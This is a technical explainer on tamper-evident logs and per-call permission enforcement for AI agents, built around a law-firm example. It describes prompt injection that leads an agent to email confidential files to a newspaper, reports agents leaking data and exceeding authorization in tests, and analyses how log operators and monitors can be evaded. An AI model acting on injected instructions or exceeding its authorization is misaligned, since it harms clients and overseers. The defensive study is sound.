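Suppose entry 4 records an email about the client's case. The client has the entry and a root hash from a witness, and the firm sends her the hashes c, g and l. She hashes entry 4 to get d. She then hashes c and d together to get h, g and h to get k, and k and l to get the root. If her result equals the witness's root, entry 4 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and it doesn't require the firm to show her any other entries.

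Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 640 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, for an agent log of 10,000 entries.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log begins with the same entries as a shorter one. Suppose the witness stored a checkpoint when the log had four entries and the root was k. The log now has seven, and the firm sends the new root together with l, the hash that covers the last three entries. The witness hashes k and l together. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged, and the witness has confirmed this without seeing any of them. This proof needs only one hash because the first four entries fill a complete half of the tree. A proof from three entries to seven takes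 four hashes, and a proof for a log of a million entries takes at most 21.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification for such services, sets out the exchange step by step. The operator's software sends the size of the previous checkpoint, the consistency proof and the new signed checkpoint. The witness then:

1. checks the signature against the key it has on file for that log
2. checks that the stated previous size matches the last checkpoint it signed
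3. verifies the consistency proof
4. saves the new checkpoint and returns its own signature with the time.

If the administrator deleted entry 3 and recomputed the log, step 3 fails and the witness refuses to sign. The witness only has to store the latest checkpoint for each log, so one small service can handle many logs. Mih recommends keeping every checkpoint, because old ones can expose forgeries made with a stolen signing key. Some services only date the checkpoints they receive, without comparing them to earlier ones. Their signature shows that a checkpoint existed at a certain time, but not that it continues the previous one.

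### Between checkpoints, and between readers

Entries written since the last checkpoint have no outside protection. If the law firm sends a checkpoint every midnight and the agent emails the newspaper at 10:02, an administrator has almost fourteen hours to remove the entry and recompute the chain. The midnight checkpoint will then cover a log that shows no sign of the entry. Mih's proposal therefore forbids producers from presenting entries after the latest witnessed checkpoint as stronger evidence than an unwitnessed log. An administrator can also use this interval to insert a backdated entry, such as an approval that nobody gave.

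More frequent checkpoints shorten the interval. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) calculates that, for an agent taking one action per second, the interval is 10 seconds with a checkpoint every ten actions and about 17 minutes with one every thousand. Real agents work in bursts, so a fixed number of actions may take much longer on a quiet day. A time-based rule is easier for an outside party to check.

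An operator can also delay a checkpoint while it edits the log. Mih requires the operator to declare a maximum interval between checkpoints, so that a late one can be detected. As brian_kuan pointed out on Hacker News, a customer who expects checkpoints will notice when they stop arriving. This works only if someone is watching for them, and a missing checkpoint might also result from an ordinary outage.

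The operator may also keep two logs. The firm could show its client a version without the newspaper email and the regulator a version with it, each with valid hashes, signatures and proofs. Security researchers call this equivocation, or a split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can get around Certificate Transparency's auditing this way, and they leave the remedy to other mechanisms.

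Each remedy compares what different readers have received. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors exchange their checkpoints, or that the operator publish them where everyone receives the same ones. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording agent runs, uses cosigning, in which several independent witnesses must sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it. To maintain a split view, the operator would have to corrupt enough witnesses or keep readers from consulting the same witnesses. Even one honest witness makes this difficult if both the client and the regulator ask for its signature, because it will refuse to sign two conflicting histories.

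### Write-once storage, timestamps and blockchains

Operators can also protect a log or its checkpoints from later changes in other ways, and vendors may call any of them "immutable". These methods differ mainly in whom the reader has to trust.

| Method | How it works | Whom or what the reader must trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | The storage system refuses changes and deletions, often for a set period | Whoever runs the storage | The operator may run it |
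| Trusted timestamp | An authority signs a hash together with the time | The authority | It may date two conflicting logs without noticing |
| Witness | Another party checks that each checkpoint extends the last | The witness | It may collude with the operator or shut down |
| Blockchain anchor | The operator publishes a hash on a public ledger | The ledger's continued operation | The ledger holds no entries |

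Write-once storage is the only method here that tries to prevent changes to the entries. It protects them only if the equipment works correctly, as Crosby and Wallach said of the commercial products of their day. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit, where the firm checks its own staff. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) objects that an append-only log under the operator's control still leaves the reader relying on the operator, which matters in a dispute with an outside party.

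*Mandato* puts ordinary trusted timestamps on its checkpoints and plans to use "qualified" ones from providers recognised under the EU's eIDAS regulation. Qualified timestamps would give the checkpoints a legal presumption of integrity.

A public blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so that no single party can easily rewrite it. Anchoring a log means publishing its latest hash there. The main advantage is that two companies in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on a witness or timestamping authority. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that anchoring 100,000 actions, with one anchor per hundred, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a secondary network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. They measured the computing work of 100 real transactions on a test network and assumed the fees, which fluctuate.

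If the operator loses the log entries, a hash anchored on a blockchain proves only that some log existed. The reader also has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, because an operator with two accounts could anchor two histories. Bindschaedler and colleagues showed that anchoring works, but they did not compare it with timestamps or signed checkpoints, which are cheaper. Anchoring is probably not worth more than these options for a law firm and a client who can agree on a witness when they sign the contract.

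### Three agent systems and their costs

*Right to History* describes PunkGo, a program for people who run agents on their own computers. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks it against the agent's permissions, adds it to a Merkle-tree log and returns a receipt. In one of the paper's tests, Zhang submitted five actions and then changed the third directly in the database. The changed record's hash no longer matched, and the inclusion proof failed.

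On a fast desktop computer, recording took a median of 0.7 milliseconds for read actions and about 1.3 for the others, or roughly 400 actions per second. Producing an inclusion proof took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries because the prototype loads every stored hash first, which also made a planned test with 100,000 entries impractical. A Merkle tree needs only a few hashes for each proof, so loading them all is a flaw in the prototype.

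PunkGo protects its log against the agent but not against someone with full control of the computer. Zhang acknowledges that such a person could stop the program, edit the database and rebuild the tree, and PunkGo does not yet send its root hashes to anyone outside. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. The log can therefore help an owner find out what an agent submitted, but a third party in a dispute with the owner has little reason to trust it. The agent also carries out commands and reports the results itself, and PunkGo checks only the format of the report.

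The Agent Flight Recorder adds the outside commitment that PunkGo lacks. It records the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval and the result. It chains these records and groups every hundred into a Merkle tree, then links each tree's root to the previous one and publishes the linked root on a blockchain. The operator keeps the full contents and can encrypt each record separately, so it can give an auditor the keys to selected records without revealing the rest.

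Recording an action took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain text log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest one percent took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the software prepares a blockchain transaction after every hundredth record. These delays, like the one Aegis adds, are small compared with a model's response time. The figures come mostly from synthetic workloads, although a replay of 38 real actions by a coding agent showed a similar pattern.

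Bindschaedler and colleagues also tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions and added the protections one at a time.

| Tampering | Hash chain alone | With Merkle trees | With blockchain anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Change the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second valid history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

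The chain alone detected every edit and deletion except those to the last record, which had no later record to reveal the change. The high scores in the first three rows evidently depend on the attacker leaving the other hashes unchanged, since a fully recomputed chain is also valid. The last row is therefore the relevant one for a client who distrusts the operator, and in that row only comparison with an outside anchor detected any tampering.

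Kuan's halo-record is the simplest of the three. It runs inside the agent's software and writes each tool call, model call, data access or approval as one line in a file. Each line has a SHA-256 hash computed partly from the previous line's hash. The file keeps hashes and redacted summaries of the arguments instead of the raw values. There is no Merkle tree, so checking one line means checking the chain. An optional command sends the number of records and the latest hash to a witness.

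The pages on halo-record give no speed measurements, but *AuditWeave* (2026) gives a sense of how long recording takes. It describes another Python recorder with a hash chain, which handled about 44,600 events per second on one processor core. Recording an event took 93 times as long as adding an item to a plain list, but still only about 22 microseconds.

Finding a witness is harder than paying for the computation. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* reports that Kuan intends to fund his work by running a witness service. He told the publication that vendors would adopt such logs because they help close deals, but that most users so far were engineers and security researchers trying out the package. One Hacker News reader thought the main difficulty was that no well-known organisation hosts a witness. If vendors pay for the service, the witness will depend financially on the companies whose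 logs it checks. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but they are subject to professional rules and liability that may not apply to a new witness service. A customer could avoid the problem by storing the checkpoints itself.

### What "immutable" guarantees

Suppose a reader has the operator's log and a witness's checkpoint for its first *n* entries. If those entries reproduce the hash in the checkpoint, they are the same entries, in the same order, as the ones the operator committed to when it produced the checkpoint. This conclusion depends on four assumptions:

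- Nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash, or forge the witness's signature.
- The witness is independent of the operator and has kept the checkpoint. If there are several witnesses, enough of them are honest. Sigsum, for example, assumes that the number that stop following the protocol stays within a set limit.
- The reader knows which log the checkpoint belongs to, and other readers are checking against the same history.
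- Somebody makes the comparison. Crosby and Wallach point out that if an operator knows nobody will check an entry, it can change that entry without being discovered.

The guarantee covers only what the harness wrote, which may be false or incomplete. A failed check also does not restore the original entry. To recover it, the reader needs a copy that someone else has kept.

A vendor that calls such a log "immutable" usually means that the operator can still change an entry, but an outside party can detect any change made after the first witnessed checkpoint that covers it. Without a witness, the term means only that the operator would have to recompute some hashes to hide a change.

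## How a permission policy is enforced on each tool call

A tamper-evident log protects the record of an email after the agent has sent it. To stop an email from being sent, the firm needs a component that checks each tool call before the call takes effect. Security engineers have had a standard description of such a component since the 1970s.

### The reference monitor

In 1972, James Anderson described the reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. It is a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource, such as a file. It has to meet three requirements:

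- It is tamperproof, so the programs it controls cannot change it.
- It is always invoked, so no program can reach the resource without it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly.

The document agent breaks the first requirement if it can run commands on the machine that stores its permission policy, because it could edit the policy. The second requirement, now usually called complete mediation, is that every action must pass through the enforcement point before it reaches its target. The third is a reason not to rely on a second language model to judge each call. That model may catch attacks that fixed rules miss, but nobody can work out in advance how it will respond to every input.

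Early reference monitors controlled files and memory from inside the operating system. For agents, Surapani and colleagues argue for a check at each tool call instead of one broad permission at the start of the task. An operating system can detect that a program is connecting to the mail server, but it has no information about which attachment a lawyer approved.

### Access lists, capabilities and the confused deputy

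A reference monitor requires a record of who may do what. One approach is to give each resource an access list of the accounts that may use it. The other is to give each program unforgeable tokens called capabilities, which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described in 1966. A program cannot open a file without the token for that file.

The two approaches give different results when a program works for someone who has fewer rights than it does. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. According to a summary by EPFL, a Swiss university, the compiler also had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer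 named the billing file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permissions, and the compiler could write to that file even though the customer could not.

The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority. The document agent could become one too. Suppose its account is on the access list of every matter folder, and a trainee who may open only one folder asks it to summarise another. The file server finds the agent's account on the list and opens the folder. In a capability system, the trainee would have to pass the agent a capability for that folder, which the trainee does not have.

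The claim in EPFL's summary that capability systems protect against this problem and access lists do not is only partly true for agents. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which text from an untrusted source causes the agent to misuse the user's authority. If the document agent holds one capability to read the matter folder and another to email any address, a hidden instruction in a letter from the opposing side could make it use both, with a valid token for each step. A capability to email only the outside counsel would prevent this particular misuse. An access-list system can also be improved by sending the user's identity along with the agent's and checking both.

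### One policy, two emails

The law firm's email rule, written so that a program could check it, might look like this:

```
email policy, version 3
default: deny

allow send_email if
    the recipient's domain is outside-counsel.example
    and a lawyer has approved this recipient and this attachment hash
    and that approval is less than 15 minutes old
```

The *decision point* compares a requested tool call with the policy and returns a verdict. The *enforcement point* holds the call until the verdict arrives, then either carries out the call or blocks it. One program can do both jobs, but a firm with many agents may prefer to separate them so that it can keep all its rules in one decision point.

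Suppose the agent emails the summary to outside counsel at 10:02. At 10:06, it reads a letter from the opposing side that contains a hidden instruction, then tries to send the same file to a newspaper.

| Step | Email to the outside counsel | Email to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| Request | `send_email`, an address at outside-counsel.example, attachment 9f2c…e1 | `send_email`, an address at newspaper.example, attachment 9f2c…e1 |
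| Decision point | The domain matches, and a lawyer approved this address and file three seconds ago: allow | The domain does not match: deny |
| Enforcement point | Passes the call to the mail server | Withholds the call and returns the reason to the model |
| Effect | The mail server delivers the message | No message leaves the firm |
| Decision record | Time, arguments, policy version 3, approval g-5531, "allow" | Time, arguments, policy version 3, failed condition (recipient's domain), "deny" |

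The policy requires the attachment's hash because an approval based only on the file name would still apply if the agent later changed the file's contents. The policy doesn't stop the agent from sending the approved email to the outside counsel twenty times within the 15 minutes. The firm could prevent this by making each approval valid for one message.

The approval must also come from somewhere the model cannot write to. If the agent could add "approved: yes" to its own request, a hidden instruction could cause it to do so. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) requires that no part of a policy come from a model's output at any stage, including when the operator first writes the rules. The operator must also keep the policy unchanged during the conversation.

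The decision record shows what the decision point returned. It does not show that an allowed email was delivered, because the mail server could still reject it. Proving to a client that the enforcement point was in the agent's path requires other evidence.

### Giving an agent a tool and authorizing a call

Many agent frameworks check less than this email policy does. They let the developer choose which tools an agent has, and they check that each call has the right form. For `send_email`, such a check might confirm that the recipient field contains an email address, so the newspaper's address would pass.

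Choosing which tools an agent gets determines what it can do, and Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating". Authorizing a call means deciding whether this agent may make this call, with these argument values, for this user. A framework that gives an agent a refund tool and accepts any well-formed amount and destination leaves authorization to the model.

The paper audits public source code from three projects, each at fixed versions, to see whether they authorize tool calls by default. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a deterministic check that examines the argument values before the tool runs and refuses the call if it cannot reach a decision. None of the three projects had such a check by default.

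- *LangChain and LangGraph* are related frameworks for building agents, which the audit counts as one project. Their code looks up the tool by name, usually checks the form of the input and runs the tool. Developers can attach code that observes calls, but its return value does not block them. They can also add a step for human approval, which is not on by default.
- *LlamaIndex*, another agent framework, checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments. A person is asked only if the tool's author has written that step into the tool.
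- *Stripe Agent Toolkit* connects agents to the payment company Stripe. It lets developers restrict which actions an agent can take, and Stripe's access keys can be restricted too. Within those limits, the public code forwards the model's choice of amount, customer and other payment details.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a simulated merchant system with LangChain. The test used a fixed tool call, standing in for a manipulated model's output, that would change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain ran the call. ScopeGate, a checking program Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

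ScopeGate also refused all 48 unauthorized calls in a prepared set, which included altered tool names and invisible characters in arguments. In another test, a language model playing the attacker received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal, so it could adapt. It made 29 unauthorized attempts in 40 rounds, and ScopeGate refused them all. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but ten is too few to estimate how often it would block ordinary work.

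The audit examined default behavior. A company that builds an agent with LangChain can add its own authorization check, and many probably do. Stripe's remote service may also perform checks that do not appear in its public code. The person who conducted the audit also developed the proposed remedy, though anyone can inspect the code versions listed in the paper. The finding is therefore good evidence that a product's use of LangChain is not enough to determine whether anyone checks the recipient of an email, but it does not show that any particular product omits that check.

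The gap matters more if models often request unauthorized actions. Mellafe Zuvic cites a companion test of 27 models, which presented the harmful action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60 percent of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19 percent. Some models in both groups attempted it far more often than their group's average. The test counted attempts in a simulation built from one author's scenarios, so it does not measure how often attacks on real companies succeed.

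### Default deny and failing closed

The email policy begins with "default: deny", so the decision point refuses any call that no rule allows. If someone connects a new file-sharing tool to the agent, the agent cannot use it until the firm writes a rule that allows it. If the default were "allow", the agent could use the tool immediately, and the firm would have to think of every harmful use in advance.

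*AEGIS* (2026) describes a policy add-on for tool gateways, unrelated to Aegis, the tool-call firewall that Nian and colleagues use as an example. The add-on keeps a catalogue of known tools and checks calls to them against limits. It treats calls to any other tool as outside the scope of the policy. An operator's claim that the add-on rejects every call over the limit would therefore be true only of calls to tools already in the catalogue.

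Failing closed means refusing a call when the check itself breaks down, for instance because the decision point is offline or cannot read the request. Small programming errors can defeat this. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was greater than a ceiling. Software can represent an invalid number as "NaN" ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is greater than something returns false, so a payment of NaN passed. The corrected version allows a payment only if the amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and it refuses the call if any error occurs.

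If the system fails closed, an outage at the decision point stops the agent's work. A law firm can probably accept an hour without automated emails. Where a delay could cause harm, as with an agent that handles emergency calls, the operator may need a person to take over during an outage.

### Credentials that expire and rights that shrink

A policy check is easier to enforce if the agent has no credentials that let it bypass the check. Noyan observes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent one fixed set of credentials covering every tool its role might need. The paper proposes issuing permissions for each task instead, up to a limit for the role, and prohibiting dangerous combinations, because an agent cannot misuse a credential it doesn't have, however it was manipulated. Noyan has so far tested only the written policy and a set of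 600 invented tasks, so it is unknown how well software would choose the right permissions for each task.

Short-lived credentials apply the same idea to time. If the agent's token for the matter folder expires after 15 minutes, a thief who copies it can use it for at most 15 minutes, instead of for months. A stricter arrangement is to keep the mail server's password at the enforcement point, which adds it only to calls that the policy allows. If the agent bypasses the enforcement point, the mail server rejects its calls because they lack the password.

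Rights should also narrow when one agent delegates to another. Suppose a lawyer may open twelve matter folders. She gives the document agent access to one folder and permission to email the outside counsel. The document agent then asks a research agent to check two precedents cited in the folder, and gives it read access to those two files and no email. Written as sets, the rule is:

research agent's rights ⊆ document agent's rights ⊆ lawyer's rights

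The arrangement fails if the document agent passes on its own token, because the research agent then receives all of the document agent's rights. Surapani and colleagues also warn against confusing authentication, which establishes who is making a request, with authorization, which establishes whether they may make it. A valid token confirms the research agent's identity, but the decision point must still check whether the lawyer's task covers the request.

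### Rules about where data came from

The email policy checks one call at a time, so it cannot express a rule that depends on what the agent did earlier, such as "do not send confidential material outside the firm after reading something from the opposing side". In February 2026, a research team described PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems), which can enforce such rules. The team has since renamed it FORGE, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version.

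FORGE keeps a graph of everything that happens during a run. Each message, tool call and result is a point in the graph, and an arrow connects it to every later event that it may have influenced. An operator writes the rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. Adapted to the law firm, the team's main example would look like this:

```
Untrusted(x)    :- OpposingSideFile(x).
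Untrusted(x)    :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).
Confidential(x) :- ClientFile(x).
Confidential(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Confidential(y).
Deny(x)         :- ExternalEmail(x), Untrusted(x), Confidential(x).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The second line means that an event is untrusted if it depends on an untrusted event, however many steps lie between them.

Suppose the agent reads a letter from the opposing side and a confidential client memo, writes a summary, and then requests an email to the newspaper. The summary depends on the letter and the memo, so it is both untrusted and confidential, and so is the email, which depends on the summary. Because the email would also go outside the firm, the last line denies it, and FORGE blocks the call before it reaches the mail server. The rule works even if nobody recognises the hidden instruction. If one rule allows an action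 and another denies it, the action is denied.

The same rule would also block the email the lawyer wanted, because the outside counsel is an external recipient too and the summary draws on the same letter and memo. FORGE makes this more likely because it treats everything in a conversation as a possible influence on whatever the model writes next. This is safe, but once the agent has read one untrusted file, all its later output in that conversation counts as untrusted.

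Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a second kind of policy, which checks whether the user requested the individual action and whether details such as the recipient came from an acceptable source. In the law firm example, the outside counsel's address came from the lawyer's request and the newspaper's came from the opposing side's letter, so the policy could distinguish the two emails.

The team compared both approaches on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which some tool results contain hidden instructions. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The team tested each setting in five rounds of 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In the results below, the agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

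| Protection in addition to the reminder | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model selects the tools for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE, blocks important actions after untrusted input | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| FORGE, checks the source of each action's details | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

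Fewer than one percent of attacks succeeded under either FORGE policy. Under the stricter policy, which comes from an earlier system called FIDES, the agent completed only a third of its ordinary tasks. Under the more precise policy, it completed nearly twice as many, but its completion rate was still about 21 percentage points lower than without the policy. FIDES can also hide tool results from the model, so an agent using the original system might complete more tasks than one using this version of its policy.

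The success rates include some attempts that FORGE stopped. Without these, the rates fall to 0.3 and 0.2 percent. The remaining attacks changed the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test.

In a smaller experiment, an agent with access to secret files received a document containing instructions to send them to an outside address. The agent leaked data in all five trials, even though this was forbidden in its prompt. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in any of three configurations, each tested five times, and it completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials are too few to establish a low failure rate, but FORGE did much better than the prompt. A third test used a team of agents that needed a supervisor's approval before consulting US drug-label data. The agents made 40 unapproved requests in 15 runs without enforcement and none with FORGE,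 and all 15 answers were still correct. The average run took 67 seconds instead of 59 because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again.

Enforcement can also help agents complete more tasks. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average completion rate for three 2025–26 models from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, apparently because agents corrected mistakes after a refusal, though one of the models did slightly worse. In retail, the average rose only from 86.3 to 87.4 percent. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that policy compliance rose from 48 to 93 percent with the original PCAS. The FORGE and PCAS figures are not directly comparable because they come from different versions of the system and its tests.

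FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it and the graph correctly records the relevant events and the links between them. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE does not cover agent code that opens a network connection in a way FORGE doesn't monitor. If the graph lacks an arrow from the opposing side's letter to the summary, the rule will miss that link.

The guarantee covers the rules as written, which may differ from what the firm meant. FORGE can use a language model to translate ordinary instructions into Datalog, and its team recommends checking that the resulting rules cover each requirement and add nothing else. Mellafe Zuvic's ban on model output in policies would exclude this translation even with those checks. The ban seems stricter than necessary if a person reviews a short set of rules before use, though such a review becomes less reliable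 as the rules grow to hundreds of lines.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, also tracks where data came from, but it changes how the agent works. A model first turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python. The system then carries out the plan and checks each tool call based on where its data came from. Text in the opposing side's letter may affect the summary, but it can't add a step that emails the newspaper. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python, even in a restricted form, makes it hard to analyse a plan in advance and prove how information will flow. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. If a lawyer asks the agent to "deal with whatever the court's letter requires", the agent can plan little until it has read the letter. FORGE can monitor an agent that decides its steps as it goes, but the operator must have written suitable rules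 beforehand.

### What checking every call costs

Checking every call adds delay and sometimes blocks legitimate work. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) measured both effects for the Aegis firewall. Once a developer adds two lines to an agent's code, Aegis intercepts each tool call and sends it to a separate checking service. The service extracts all the text from the call's arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of known attacks and applies the operator's own rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

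The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99 percent of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Yuan and colleagues ran the test on a local installation, so the delay would probably be longer for a company whose checking service is in another data centre. In the airline test, FORGE's median decision time was under a millisecond, even with 32 agents running at once. Human approval takes far longer. Aegis checks for a reviewer's answer every two seconds and waits up to five minutes, during which the agent does nothing.

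Aegis wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 similar calls a day would be interrupted about 12 times. All six were database queries containing the word "OR", which also appears in a common attack on databases. An agent that often searches for, say, clients in London or Paris would therefore be interrupted on more than 1.2 percent of its calls. An operator can make an exception for a particular tool, but this weakens the protection for that tool.

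Yuan and colleagues also report that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set. They curated the set from techniques described in security guidance and earlier benchmarks, and the 22 patterns target the same kinds of technique, so the result mainly shows that the patterns work as intended. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of everything attackers try, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. They were not a random sample, and a real attacker can keep rewording an attack until it passes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants and does not cover calls made outside the software it intercepts.

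A search for suspicious text may also fail to distinguish the law firm's two emails, because they carry the same attachment and may have the same wording. Only a rule about recipients can distinguish them, and the firm has to write that rule itself.

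## What an enforced policy and a logged approval leave open

Suppose every tool call at the law firm passes through the enforcement point, nobody can tamper with the policy, and the checks never fail. The agent can still do things the firm wanted to prevent, because some rules cannot be enforced by any check of this kind, others are hard to write down, and the lawyer who approves an email may not have looked at it.

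### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a mechanism can enforce if it only watches a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for rules that a run breaks at a definite step. The argument rests on three conditions:

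1. The monitor watches a single run, so it must be possible to tell whether that run breaks the rule without looking at any other run.
2. The monitor cannot see the future, and a run may end at any moment. If the run so far is unacceptable, no later step may make it acceptable again.
3. The monitor has to step in at some point, so a run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps.

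Schneider's example of a qualifying rule is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. For the document agent, the rule might forbid sending external email after opening a certain client memo. The monitor only has to record whether the agent has opened the memo. If it has, the monitor can block any external email the agent then tries to send.

A monitor that can only stop an agent cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen. Schneider's example is a guarantee that a customer who has paid will receive the service. The law firm might likewise require its agent to answer every letter from the court. However long the agent has waited, it could still answer, so it never definitely breaks the rule at any step. A two-day deadline would create such a step, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because stopping the agent does not keep the deadline from passing.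 The firm's records could at least show afterwards that the deadline passed without a reply. A monitor that can also act, for instance by sending a standard reply, can enforce some rules that a monitor limited to stopping runs cannot.

Rules about information flow, which limit what others can learn from a system's behaviour, fail for a different reason. Suppose the confidential memo says whether the client is willing to settle, and the agent emails the opposing side to propose a meeting on Thursday. The email reveals nothing about the client's position if the agent would have proposed Thursday whatever the memo said. But if the agent proposes Thursday only when the client is willing to settle, an opponent who knows this can infer the client's position from the date. The monitor receives the same email in both cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what the agent would have sent if the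 memo had been different, which a single run does not show.

Operators therefore enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as the ban on external email after the agent opens the memo. This prevents the leak, but it also blocks emails that would have revealed nothing, so some work is lost, as it was under the stricter policy in the FORGE tests. Schneider points out that a stricter rule always exists, since a rule that forbids every run would satisfy any such policy.

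### Whether a right can spread

If the firm's agents can create other agents and pass on rights, the firm may also want to know whether the research agent could ever obtain the right to email people outside the firm. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied this question for operating systems in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976). In their model, a table lists the rights each user or program has to each resource, and a fixed set of commands can change the table. They asked whether any sequence of commands could give a particular program a particular right.

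They proved that this problem is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every possible system. Because the commands can create new programs and resources without limit, the table can grow to serve as the working memory of a general-purpose computer. Predicting whether a right will appear is then as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

Particular systems can still be analysed despite this result, and some restrictions make an answer always possible, such as letting each command make only a single change to the table. A Purdue University lecture, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, explains that a command that creates a program then cannot give it any rights in the same step, so all new programs start out alike. The analysis needs to consider at most one of them, which leaves a finite number of cases, although checking them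 can still take impractically long. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* notes that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more specific system in the same year, which can be analysed in time proportional to its size. Denning (1976) considered the undecidability result mainly of theoretical interest and looked for restrictions that would make it simple to decide whether information flow is secure.

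The easiest restriction for the law firm is to prevent agents from creating accounts or changing rights. The table then stays fixed, and an administrator can look up the answer. Letting agents delegate only rights they already hold is more flexible but needs more care. Suppose one agent gives the research agent access to a client folder and another gives it permission to send email. Each has passed on only a right it had, but the research agent can now read the folder and email its contents, which neither of the others could do alone.

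### Confidential content, combined steps and excess rights

The firm's email policy checks the recipient, the attachment's hash and the approval, but not what the attachment reveals. Suppose someone misfiled a page from another client's case, the agent included it in the summary, and the lawyer approved the summary without noticing. The policy allows the email, and every record of it is in order. A rule that the agent "discloses nothing confidential" would forbid this disclosure, but a program cannot decide from the fields of a tool call whether a paragraph is confidential. Zhao lists such rules among those an auditor cannot check even with all the records.

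An operator can have a second language model judge the meaning of each call, but that model will make some errors. Anthropic does this in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judging model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. In a test on 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's own staff, the system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

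In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judging model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Fixed rules would also have trouble judging consent, because it depends on what the user meant.

Steps that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. Suppose the firm must hide a witness's identity from the opposing side, and the agent helps answer that side's routine questions. One email mentions the town she lives in, another her profession, and a third the year she changed jobs. A lawyer approves each email because none identifies her, but together they do. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization are enforcement while the agent runs and limits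 on this kind of accumulation.

A monitor that records past actions can enforce some cumulative rules. A limit of five documents per case per week is a safety property, because the sixth document breaks it. But the firm has to foresee which combinations of actions are harmful, and the monitor has to receive a record of every action in them. A mail server alone cannot enforce a rule that bars an agent from sending external email once it has opened the client memo, because the server has no record of which files the agent opened. If the firm counts documents separately for each agent, two agents can together send ten without breaking the limit.

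A policy can also allow more than the task requires. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder formulated the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program should have only the access it needs for its task. In Zhao's teaching case, the agent's configuration lets it email any domain, although its task involves only one outside counsel. An enforcement point that applied this configuration perfectly would allow an email to a newspaper.

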